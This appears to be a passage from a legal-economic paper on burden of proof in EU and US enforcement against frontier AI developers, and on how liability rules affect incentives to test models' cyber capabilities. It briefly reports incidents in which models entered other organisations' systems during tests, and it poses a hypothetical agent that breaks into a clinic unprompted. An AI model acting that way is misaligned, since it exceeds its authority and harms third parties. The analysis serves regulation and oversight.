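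In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings for a fine. To do so, it needs only a prima facie finding of infringement (the evidence points to one at first sight) and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the act protects.

### The developer's right to reply

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. In an elicitation dispute, a developer that wants to answer with a new test may need longer, because the code of practice's 20 business days for most evaluations come to about four weeks. It can request an extension if it gives reasons before the deadline. The reply cannot exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes containing evidence.

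The developer can see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. It then gets every document the findings mention, with business secrets removed. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted, but they cannot share the confidential parts with the developer. Gerhard Wagner proposes a similar arrangement for product liability trials, but here the accused company is the one that cannot see some of the evidence.

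The developer will want the outside experts to check how the Commission's evaluators reached a higher score. If the preliminary findings cite a 45% result, the experts should look at the prompts, tools and failed runs behind it. But the right of access does not cover the Commission's internal documents, and the two sides could dispute whether evaluation transcripts count as internal when the findings cite only a summary. The Commission would be wise to disclose the transcripts, since the developer cannot properly answer a score without knowing how the evaluators obtained it.

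### Who bears the burden in a fine case

The AI Act does not expressly assign the burden of persuasion, but Article 101 suggests that it falls on the Commission, which must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The implementing regulation also refers to information "necessary to prove an infringement". EU competition law, which has a similar system of Commission fines, assigns the burden explicitly. Under Regulation 1/2003, the authority must prove an infringement, while a company that claims an exemption must prove that it qualifies. The AI Act seems to divide the burden in the same way, requiring the developer to prove only that its model does not belong in the strictest class.

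The presumption of innocence in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights supports this reading. The Court of Justice applied it to a competition fine in *E.ON Energie* (C-89/11 P, 2012). During an inspection in Munich in 2006, Commission officials sealed a room overnight. The next morning the seal showed signs that somebody had broken it, and the Commission fined the company €38 million. The Court accepted that any remaining doubt must benefit the accused company. But once the Commission had produced evidence that was sufficient in principle, E.ON had to prove the circumstance that it said undermined that evidence. E.ON had only suggested that the seal might have been too old to be reliable.

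That distinction would matter in an elicitation dispute. Suppose the Commission shows that attackers commonly used tools, that published research recommended testing with them, and that the developer tested without them. To rebut this evidence, the developer would need to produce test results, not just suggest that tools might have made no difference to its model. But if both sides produced good evidence and the court remained undecided, the developer would win.

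The Commission must also prove at least negligence. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21, 2023), a data protection case, the Court held that a company can be fined if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, whether or not it knew which rule it was breaking. A developer that followed a respectable but mistaken view about how many attempts were enough would have a decent defence, unless its own engineers had warned that the test was too weak.

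The Commission keeps the burden of proof even when a developer refuses access, because the AI Act has no counterpart to the product liability directive's presumption against a developer that withholds evidence. It can, however, fine the developer for refusing, and need only prove a valid request and an intentional or negligent failure to comply. The maximum fine is the same as for inadequate testing, so a developer gains little by hiding a bad test, at least if the Commission is willing to impose large fines for obstruction. A developer trying to rebut the classification of its model, by contrast, loses on that point if it withholds the evidence.

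### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, reports that each was titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

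That number overstates how many had to explain their safety work. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright and an unspecified number of leading developers about safety. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the Commission did not send the safety questions to every provider, because it was already in close contact with some. The safety questions covered how developers protect models against theft, what access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. The questions about outside evaluators come closest to an elicitation dispute, because the evaluators' level of access limits what they can find.

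Article 91 states that the provider "shall supply the information requested" and does not distinguish between a simple request and a binding one, so a developer would be unwise to treat the first request as optional. The same paper says that if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company risks a fine if it fails to answer the second, but that is the procedure in competition law.

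The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had entered other organisations' systems during tests. On 11 September a spokesman said that the Commission could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. It made the demand after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting.

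*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act reaches in these cases. A developer could argue that the act regulates models on the EU market, not accidents during internal tests elsewhere. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) favour a wider view, under which a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run and the duty to assess risk lasts throughout. But the guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, and the developer's argument is stronger for a model it never offers in the EU.

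In November the Commission asked both companies for more details on how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. On 6 December it was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A request or an investigation does not establish that either company broke the law.

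The Commission may also settle such cases without deciding who was right. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it describes informal compliance dialogues as its first choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Christoph compares the AI Act's binding commitments to those in competition law, which can end an investigation without a finding of infringement. Staff shortages make settlement more attractive. Christoph cites a recommendation that the unit supervising general-purpose models have at least 160 staff by 2030, and notes that few independent experts are qualified to evaluate the most advanced models. A settlement would be less useful to an injured patient than a reasoned decision about what the developer's tests lacked.

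### What the code of practice makes developers explain

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the code of practice agree to send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, normally before release. The report must justify the developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also describe how the developer tested the model and elicited its capabilities, compare the scores across test settings, and include random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The developer must update the report if it later has reason to think the justification no longer holds.

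The developer in the clinic example would have to disclose the lack of tools and the five attempts along with the 3% figure, and explain why these settings could support its conclusion about risk. The outside team's 45% result six months later would be a good reason to update the report.

This duty to explain is weaker than a burden of persuasion. If the AI Office finds the explanation unconvincing, the developer can still release the model, and the Commission must prove a breach of the act before it can impose a fine.

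The report still helps the Commission because it commits the developer to its reasons before anyone knows whether the model will cause harm. If the developer wrote that scores had levelled off after five attempts, but its transcripts show they were still rising, the Commission has a much easier case to prove. The report can also reveal that the developer left something out, such as an informal trial with tools that reached 40%.

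A developer that signs the code is not presumed to comply with the act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories may receive more trust and lower fines, while other developers should expect more scrutiny and may have to compare their own practices with the code. This difference in treatment does not shift the burden of persuasion in a fine case.

Explanations are useful only if somebody checks them. An open letter to EU leaders in November, which Uuk summarises, warned that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify test results. The criticism is fair, because a well-written report can make a weak test sound convincing, and random samples show how the model behaved under the developer's settings but not what it could have done under better settings.

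### The clinic example in an EU fine case

Suppose the developer trained the model with more than 10^25 operations, released it in January 2027, and did not rebut the presumption. Companies that build AI systems on somebody else's model can complain to the European Commission about inadequate evaluations, so an app maker could start the case. The AI Office also has a general complaints tool, which the patient might use.

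The AI Office first asks for the elicitation record and the reasons for the test settings. If the answers are insufficient, its experts repeat the test with tools and fifty attempts. The table shows what each side would have to prove if they also got 45%.

| Issue | Who must prove it | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model has systemic risk | The developer must disprove it | Training compute, and comparisons with other models under equal conditions |
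| The test was not state of the art | The Commission | The missing tools, and research available before release |
| The developer was at least negligent | The Commission | Staff warnings, earlier scores and the reasons for stopping at five attempts |
| The developer gave a misleading answer | The Commission | Differences between the answer and the developer's own files |
| The failure to test caused the patient's injury | Nobody | The injury may affect the size of the fine but is not an element of the breach |

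The 45% score helps with the second issue but does not settle it, because the Commission must judge the developer by the methods available when the developer ran its tests. AISI and Irregular's March 2026 research would matter more for the number of tokens and attempts. The Commission could rely on the developer's own programming tests for the missing tools, if those tests routinely used tools.

In variant A, the Commission has a good case without having to identify the criminal or show that a better test would have stopped the attack. Variant B is harder because the developer omitted a test of whether the agent breaks in without being asked, and the Commission would have to show that such a test was already part of the state of the art in January 2027. The scenario Anthropic published in September 2026 would help, but one company's experiment four months before release may not establish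 a general standard. If the developer also failed to report the break-in as a serious incident, the Commission could prove that breach much more easily.

Any fine would go to the EU, not the patient. In a damages claim, the patient could still use the Commission's reasons as evidence, even if a breach of Article 55(1)(a) does not trigger a presumption of defect.

### Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

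California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They can remove trade secrets from these documents but must keep the full versions for five years.

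The law makes developers describe their testing methods and keep their promises, but does not require any particular standard of testing. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, and must prove a breach on the ordinary civil standard. If a developer promised in its framework to run intrusion tests with tools, proof that it used none may be enough. If it promised only "appropriate cyber evaluations", the attorney general has to persuade a court that five attempts without tools were not appropriate.

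SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer would probably have to prove the exception applied, because California courts usually put that burden on whoever relies on one. The act also clearly shifts the burden when an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to a punishment such as dismissal. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. This could matter in an elicitation dispute, because an engineer who saw a higher score may be the only person willing to reveal it.

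New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made developers record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, which would have been very useful in an elicitation dispute. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul replaced most of that bill with rules modelled on California's. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial services department will oversee them. Here too, the attorney general has to prove a violation, and can seek up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones.

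Illinois's 2026 law follows the same pattern of published frameworks and enforcement by the attorney general, and adds independent audits. An audit can affect how easily the state meets its burden of persuasion, but does not shift that burden to the developer. If an auditor who has read the elicitation record tells the attorney general that the developer skipped a promised test, the developer would need a convincing explanation. A favourable audit would similarly help the developer. An audit's value as evidence depends largely on what the auditor examines. Checking whether the developer followed its own framework would reveal any departure from it, but the developer in the clinic example could pass if its framework had promised only five attempts without tools.

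### The clinic example in a California case

Suppose the developer is large enough for SB 53 to apply, and its framework promises to test for dangerous cyber capabilities "under conditions that reflect realistic attackers". The attorney general can use investigative subpoenas to obtain the full test report. A security expert then testifies that realistic attackers use tools. The developer replies that its framework left the details to its engineers. If the court finds both readings equally convincing, the attorney general loses.

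The law's definition of catastrophic risk also creates an obstacle for the attorney general. It covers a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so an attack on one clinic falls well short. It includes cyberattacks only if a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. Variant A may therefore fall outside the cyber category if the criminal directed the model closely, even if many such attacks could together do enormous damage. The attorney general would have to argue that the developer's framework promised more than the law required, and that the duty to follow the framework covers the extra promise.

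Variant B fits the cyber category better, although the size of the risk is still disputed. The attorney general's easiest case may be over a failure to report the incident rather than over the original test. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model that causes bodily injury is a critical safety incident, however few people are hurt, and the developer must report it within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer didn't report it, the attorney general would have to prove that control was lost, that this injured the patient, and that no report was made. The attorney general would not have to prove that better testing would have prevented the attack, as a patient may need to.

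### Safety claims and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can act even where no AI law requires a test. Under a rule from its 1972 case about Pfizer's sunburn remedy Un-Burn, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim about its product before making it. How much evidence is reasonable depends on factors such as the harm a false claim could do, the cost of better evidence, and what experts in the field would expect, but a company that says tests prove its claim must have tests that prove it.

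The rule requires the seller to identify the evidence it relied on and the FTC to prove that this evidence was inadequate, as a federal court in Chicago explained in *FTC v. QT* (2006), a case about bracelets sold as pain relief. The FTC did not have to run its own study to show that the bracelets failed. The seller's task resembles a burden of production, while the burden of persuasion stays with the FTC. The same default applies in the FTC's own hearings, as *Greenwich Collieries* would suggest.

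If the developer in the clinic example advertised that criminals could not use its model to break into computers, it would have to support that claim with the 3% test or something better. The FTC could then win by showing that experts would not rely on five attempts without tools to support such a broad claim. It would not need the outside team's 45% result. A reassuring test that the developer ran after making the claim would seldom help its case. But if the developer said only that "the model solved 3% of our tasks in five attempts without tools," the test would fully support its statement. If it made no safety claim, the FTC would have to rely on other theories, such as unfair conduct, which require proof of substantial consumer injury.

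The FTC has applied the rule to an AI company's accuracy claim. In 2025 it alleged that Workado had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate, when independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text. The company had trained the tool mainly on academic writing. Workado settled, so no court decided the case, but the FTC's theory would also apply to an AI developer that tested its model under narrow conditions and then made a general claim about safety.

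In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. These demands let the FTC compare what the companies said in public with what their staff knew, but they do not shift the burden of proof. For most first violations of this kind, the FTC can order a company to stop but cannot impose a civil penalty.

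## How these rules change a developer's incentive to test

A developer decides how hard to test its model long before anyone sues or investigates. That decision depends partly on its guess about whether an injured person could prove a case. If claims usually fail for lack of proof, the threat of liability gives the developer little reason to look for dangerous capabilities. If more claims succeed, thorough testing may cost less than paying compensation. But some rules on evidence can make it legally safer not to look for those capabilities.

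### How often claimants fail for lack of proof

The European Commission's review of the old product liability directive, *Evaluation of Council Directive 85/374/EEC of 25 July 1985* (2018), has the best count of court claims. The Commission's contractor found 798 claims across the member states between 2000 and 2016, of which claimants won 476, or about 60%. Of the rejected claims, 32% failed because the claimant could not prove a defect and 21% because the claimant could not prove causation. Together, these make up 169 claims, about one in five of the total.

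The count is far from complete. For France, the researchers could search only appeal and supreme court decisions. The first study had found around 50 to 60 court cases a year, but the European Commission extrapolated from selected national databases in its *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) on the new directive and estimated 209 to 452. Lawyers and industry associations suggested that six or seven times as many claims might settle out of court.

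Court records also don't show how many people gave up because a lawyer told them they would never prove their case, so the 169 failures may understate the problem. But some of the 169 claimants presumably lost because the product had no defect.

In its 2018 report to the EU's legislators, *Application of the Council Directive on the approximation of the laws*, the European Commission called proving the causal link the hardest step for claimants, although more claimants in its own count had failed to prove the defect. It still described proof of the link as a requirement that "cannot be set aside".

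In the consultation for the 2022 assessment, 135 of 139 consumer groups, other non-governmental organisations and members of the public told the European Commission that technical complexity makes it difficult, to a large or very large extent, to prove liability. Only 45 of 101 businesses agreed. People with a stake in the outcome are the most likely to answer such a consultation, so these figures do not measure how often proof fails. The businesses' answers are more informative, because nearly half of the businesses acknowledged a problem they had an interest in denying.

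Neither the count nor the consultation provides much evidence about AI. The 2018 researchers found only one case about new digital technology, a Bulgarian claim for about €800 over files lost from a faulty external hard drive. The owner's claim failed because he could not prove the files had ever been on the drive.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues relied on invented accidents instead. In a fault claim, the carelessness could lie in designing, securing, updating or monitoring the system, and could involve data collectors and annotators as well as the developer. The researchers identify four features of some AI systems that make proof difficult:

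- they learn statistical patterns instead of causes, so a vision system may fail to recognise a familiar object in new lighting;
- their workings are opaque;
- they can behave unpredictably in situations that their training did not cover; and
- some continue to learn in use, so the system an expert examines may differ from the one that caused the accident.

This method can show which steps in a claim are difficult, but not how many real claimants would fail at them. The researchers, who worked for the Commission's own research centre, chose machines that cause physical damage and left out cases involving only software, so their reasoning applies to the clinic example only by analogy.

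### When silence gives a developer away

A developer with good test results usually wants people to see them. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed how this can force sellers with worse results to disclose theirs too. If everyone knows that a seller has the facts and could prove them, buyers will treat silence as bad news.

Suppose five developers have all run the same strong test, and their models solved 5%, 15%, 25%, 35% and 45% of intrusion tasks. Hospitals choosing a model prefer a low score. If nobody publishes, the hospitals assume each model scored the average, 25%, so the developers with 5% and 15% gain by publishing. The hospitals then assume the other three scored their average, 35%, so the developer with 25% publishes, followed by the one with 35%. The last developer might as well publish too, because the hospitals can work out that its score is 45%.

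This no longer holds if a developer may be silent because it never ran the test. Suppose there are ten developers, two each with true scores of 5%, 15%, 25%, 35% and 45%, and only one of each pair has tested. The tested developers with 5%, 15% and 25% publish. Those with 35% and 45% stay silent, and the hospitals cannot distinguish them from the five that never tested. The average true score of the seven silent developers is about 29%, so a developer that knows its model scores 45% looks much better by staying silent.

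The EU directive has a similar gap. Its presumption against a developer that withholds evidence discourages the developer from hiding the results of a strong test, but not from skipping the test.

### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled companies that can pay to find out how dangerous their products are. In their model, fewer companies test when disclosure is mandatory, for two reasons. A company that tests must publish bad results as well as good ones, whereas under voluntary disclosure it would publish only the good ones. A company that doesn't test also suffers less for it, because buyers no longer suspect it of hiding bad results.

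A simplified example shows how large this effect can be. A developer earns €100 million if buyers know its model is safe and €40 million if they know it is dangerous. One model in five is dangerous, and buyers pay less in proportion to the risk.

Under mandatory disclosure, buyers assume that an untested model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and it earns €88 million. A developer that tests will earn €100 million four times out of five and €40 million otherwise, which also averages €88 million. It has paid for the test and gained nothing. (In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model it gains something, because it can adjust its price to what it learns.)

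Suppose disclosure is voluntary and half the developers test. A third of the developers that stay silent then have dangerous models, and a silent developer earns €80 million. A developer that tests can publish a good result and hide a bad one, so it expects to earn €96 million before the cost of the test. It would therefore pay up to €16 million to test.

Mandatory disclosure may still be better overall, since it warns buyers about dangers that companies have already found. Polinsky and Shavell show only that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better. Shavell's earlier model, in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), favoured mandatory disclosure for sellers, on the grounds that voluntary disclosure gives people too much reason to gather information. Both models predict more investigation when people can keep the results to themselves, but they differ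 on whether the extra investigation is worth its cost.

The 2010 result does not fully apply to court-ordered disclosure, because it concerns announcements to buyers, whereas a court can keep test records confidential. It also depends on the liability rule. It holds when companies are not liable at all, and it holds under negligence because the companies in the model take proper care and so never have to pay. Under strict liability, mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect, because buyers who are always compensated do not mind the risk.

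EU product liability is formally strict, but that could solve the incentive problem only if victims always received compensation. Many do not, because they cannot prove their case. The clinic's patient also did not buy the model and had no chance to read its test results and avoid it.

Polinsky and Shavell add that mandatory disclosure would be harmless if the government could perfectly regulate how much companies test. Real testing rules have gaps. American rules required bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not a heavier one. Mattress makers had to expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but did not have to test whether the smoke was toxic. A rule that required AI developers to run five attempts per task, but did not require them to test with tools, would leave a similar gap.

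### When testing costs less than liability

Suppose a strong test costs €2 million and there is a 20% chance that the model has a dangerous capability. If it does, the capability would cause €100 million of harm unless the developer spends €10 million on better safeguards. Testing, and adding the safeguards if they are needed, costs an average of €4 million (€2 million for the test plus 20% of €10 million). This prevents an average of €20 million in harm, so it is worthwhile for society.

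The developer compares the €4 million with what it expects to pay in compensation. If claimants win 10% of the time, its expected liability is 20% × 10% × €100 million, or €2 million, and it does not test. If a presumption raises their success rate to 50%, expected liability is €10 million and testing saves the developer €6 million. The tipping point is a success rate of 20%. In general, a developer that cares only about cost will test if

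*p* × *w* × *H* > *c* + *p* × *F*,

where *p* is the chance that the capability exists, *w* is the share of the harm that the developer has to pay for, *H* is the harm, *c* is the cost of the test and *F* is the cost of the fix.

The share *w* must account for victims who never sue. If a quarter sue and 60% of those win, as in the Commission's count, the developer pays for only 15% of the harm and does not test. If a third sue and the same proportion win, it pays for 20% and reaches the tipping point. Help with the cost of bringing a claim could therefore matter as much as a presumption.

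A presumption may also raise the success rate by much less than a jump from 10% to 50%. The European Commission assumed in 2022 that better access to information and more uniform presumptions would increase the number of successful claims about complex products by 7%. That would raise a 10% success rate to 10.7% and bring expected liability to €2.14 million, and the developer still would not test.

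Other limits on liability weaken the incentive further. If €40 million of the harm consists of ransom payments and lost income that the directive does not cover, the tipping point rises from 20% to 33%. A start-up with €8 million in assets cannot pay more than that, so even at a 50% success rate its expected loss is only €0.8 million. Insurance would give its victims a better chance of payment. The Commission found that 79% of producers had some cover for product liability. But testing saves an insured developer money only if the insurer examines the tests and adjusts the premium.

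### When test records make a developer easier to sue

Test records can help a claimant, as DIHK fears. They may show, for example, that a developer knew about a capability and released the model anyway. If having such records raises the risk of liability and lacking them does not, a developer can save money by not testing.

The table uses the same costs for a case where the new safeguards prevent only three-quarters of the harm, so victims can still sue a developer that tested. All costs are averages in millions of euros.

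| Share of harm paid without test records | Share paid with test records | Cost of not testing | Cost of testing and fixing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.0 | 4.5 | Not testing |
| 30% | 30% | 6.0 | 5.5 | Testing |
| 50% | 50% | 10.0 | 6.5 | Testing |
| 10% | 50% | 2.0 | 6.5 | Not testing |
| 30% | 50% | 6.0 | 6.5 | Not testing |

The second and last rows show the perverse effect. When victims recover 30% from every developer, the developer tests. If the law then raises recovery to 50%, but only against developers with test records, the developer stops testing. Expected harm rises from €5 million to €20 million, even though victims' formal rights have improved.

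A burden shift for missing tests addresses this by making it risky to have no records, but it must also depend on the quality of the test. Suppose that having any test record at all reduced the share a developer pays from 50% to 10%. With a €200,000 test that finds the capability one time in ten, the developer's total costs would be just over €2 million, compared with at least €4 million with the strong test. The developer would therefore choose the weaker test, five attempts without tools, and document it thoroughly.

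### Industry's objections and the evidence from other countries

German industry opposed much of the new law while it was in parliament. In *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts wird kritisch gesehen* (2026), the Federation of German Industries (BDI) warned of legal uncertainty, abusive lawsuits and damage to innovation. It was pleased that the bill did not go beyond the directive, and asked for its rules on disclosure and proof to be interpreted narrowly.

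DIHK expects easier claims to make products more expensive. It worries most about small German companies that build foreign software into their products. An injured customer will probably sue the German company first, and that company must then try to recover the money from its supplier abroad. The supplier may be in the United States, where courts have mostly rejected product liability for software. A small app maker that uses an American AI model would be in this position.

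The European Commission forecast a much smaller effect. It estimated that the disclosure rules and presumptions, along with a longer liability period and the removal of a €500 minimum for property claims, would raise insurance premiums by €14 million to €29 million a year across the EU. That is less than 0.1% of the €33.4 billion that companies paid for product liability insurance in 2021.

The forecast rests on assumptions from interested parties and the Commission's contractor, not on observed changes in premiums. *Impact assessment / Product Liability Directive*, from the Commission's internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rated the assessment "positive with reservations". The forecast is also an average across all products, which makes it a poor guide to the cost for the few developers of the most powerful models. If the forecast is right, the presumptions will cost companies almost nothing,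 but they will also do little to make companies test.

Experience within the EU does not suggest that these rules lead to a flood of speculative lawsuits. The Commission's contractor found disclosure rules of some kind in 23 of the 24 member states it examined, although in several of them, including Germany, the claimant had to name the document. Courts in many countries also eased the burden of proof in difficult cases. Yet claims in the 2018 count rose only from 30 in 2000 to 59 in 2016. Business groups themselves argued that national courts already had the tools they needed, which is hard to reconcile with the warning that similar tools in a directive would be ruinous.

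Five countries removed the state-of-knowledge defence for some or all products. The European Commission found that these countries had only marginally more claims per person than the others. This is weak evidence of how easier proof affects the number of claims, because the defence accounted for just 4% of rejected claims.

DIHK's stronger point is that the new rules arrive alongside collective lawsuits and outside investors who fund them. The Commission expects collective claims for property damage to remain very rare, but one fault in a hosted AI model could affect thousands of customers on the same day. Expensive evidence can also push a developer to settle a weak claim. A developer facing a €20,000 claim may settle rather than spend roughly $50,000 on computing for a neutral expert's tests, even if it expects to win.

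American research on medical devices suggests that liability can either encourage or discourage innovation. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in 2017 that inventors patented fewer devices after states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, perhaps because those customers then had less reason to buy safer equipment. In a later study, they found that when liability risk surged around 1990 for companies that supplied plastics for medical implants, innovation in implants fell sharply, but the suppliers' own innovation did not.

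The second finding is very worrying for AI because developers of general-purpose models are suppliers too. A developer that earns little from medical apps might refuse to serve them if each one exposes it to large claims. Patients would then lose useful products along with dangerous ones.

**South Korea.** South Korea eased the burden of proof for all products in 2017, after toxic humidifier disinfectants had injured thousands of people, many of them fatally. Under the amended Product Liability Act, which took effect in April 2018, a court presumes both a defect and causation if the claimant proves that:

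- the harm occurred during normal use;
- its cause was within the manufacturer's practical control; and
- such harm does not ordinarily occur without a defect.

The manufacturer can rebut the presumption by proving another cause.

Claimants can still lose. In December 2022 a car sped out of control in Gangneung, killing the driver's 12-year-old grandson. The family blamed the car, but in May 2025 a district court dismissed their claim after finding that the driver had probably pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. A claimant in such a case has to prove normal use, which is the point in dispute. The patient in variant A would have the same difficulty, because breaking into a clinic is unlikely to count as normal use.

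The South Korean reform is poor evidence of how a presumption of defect affects innovation or testing. Courts there had presumed defects in similar circumstances since a 2000 case about an exploding television, so the new law partly confirmed existing practice. At the same time, the law introduced damages of up to three times the loss for a manufacturer that knew of a defect, took no necessary measures and thereby caused death or serious injury.

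Triple damages give a developer a strong reason to fix a danger it has found. But because they depend on whether the developer knew of the danger, they can also give it a reason not to look, as in the last row of the table. A developer that never ran the stronger test can say it did not know.
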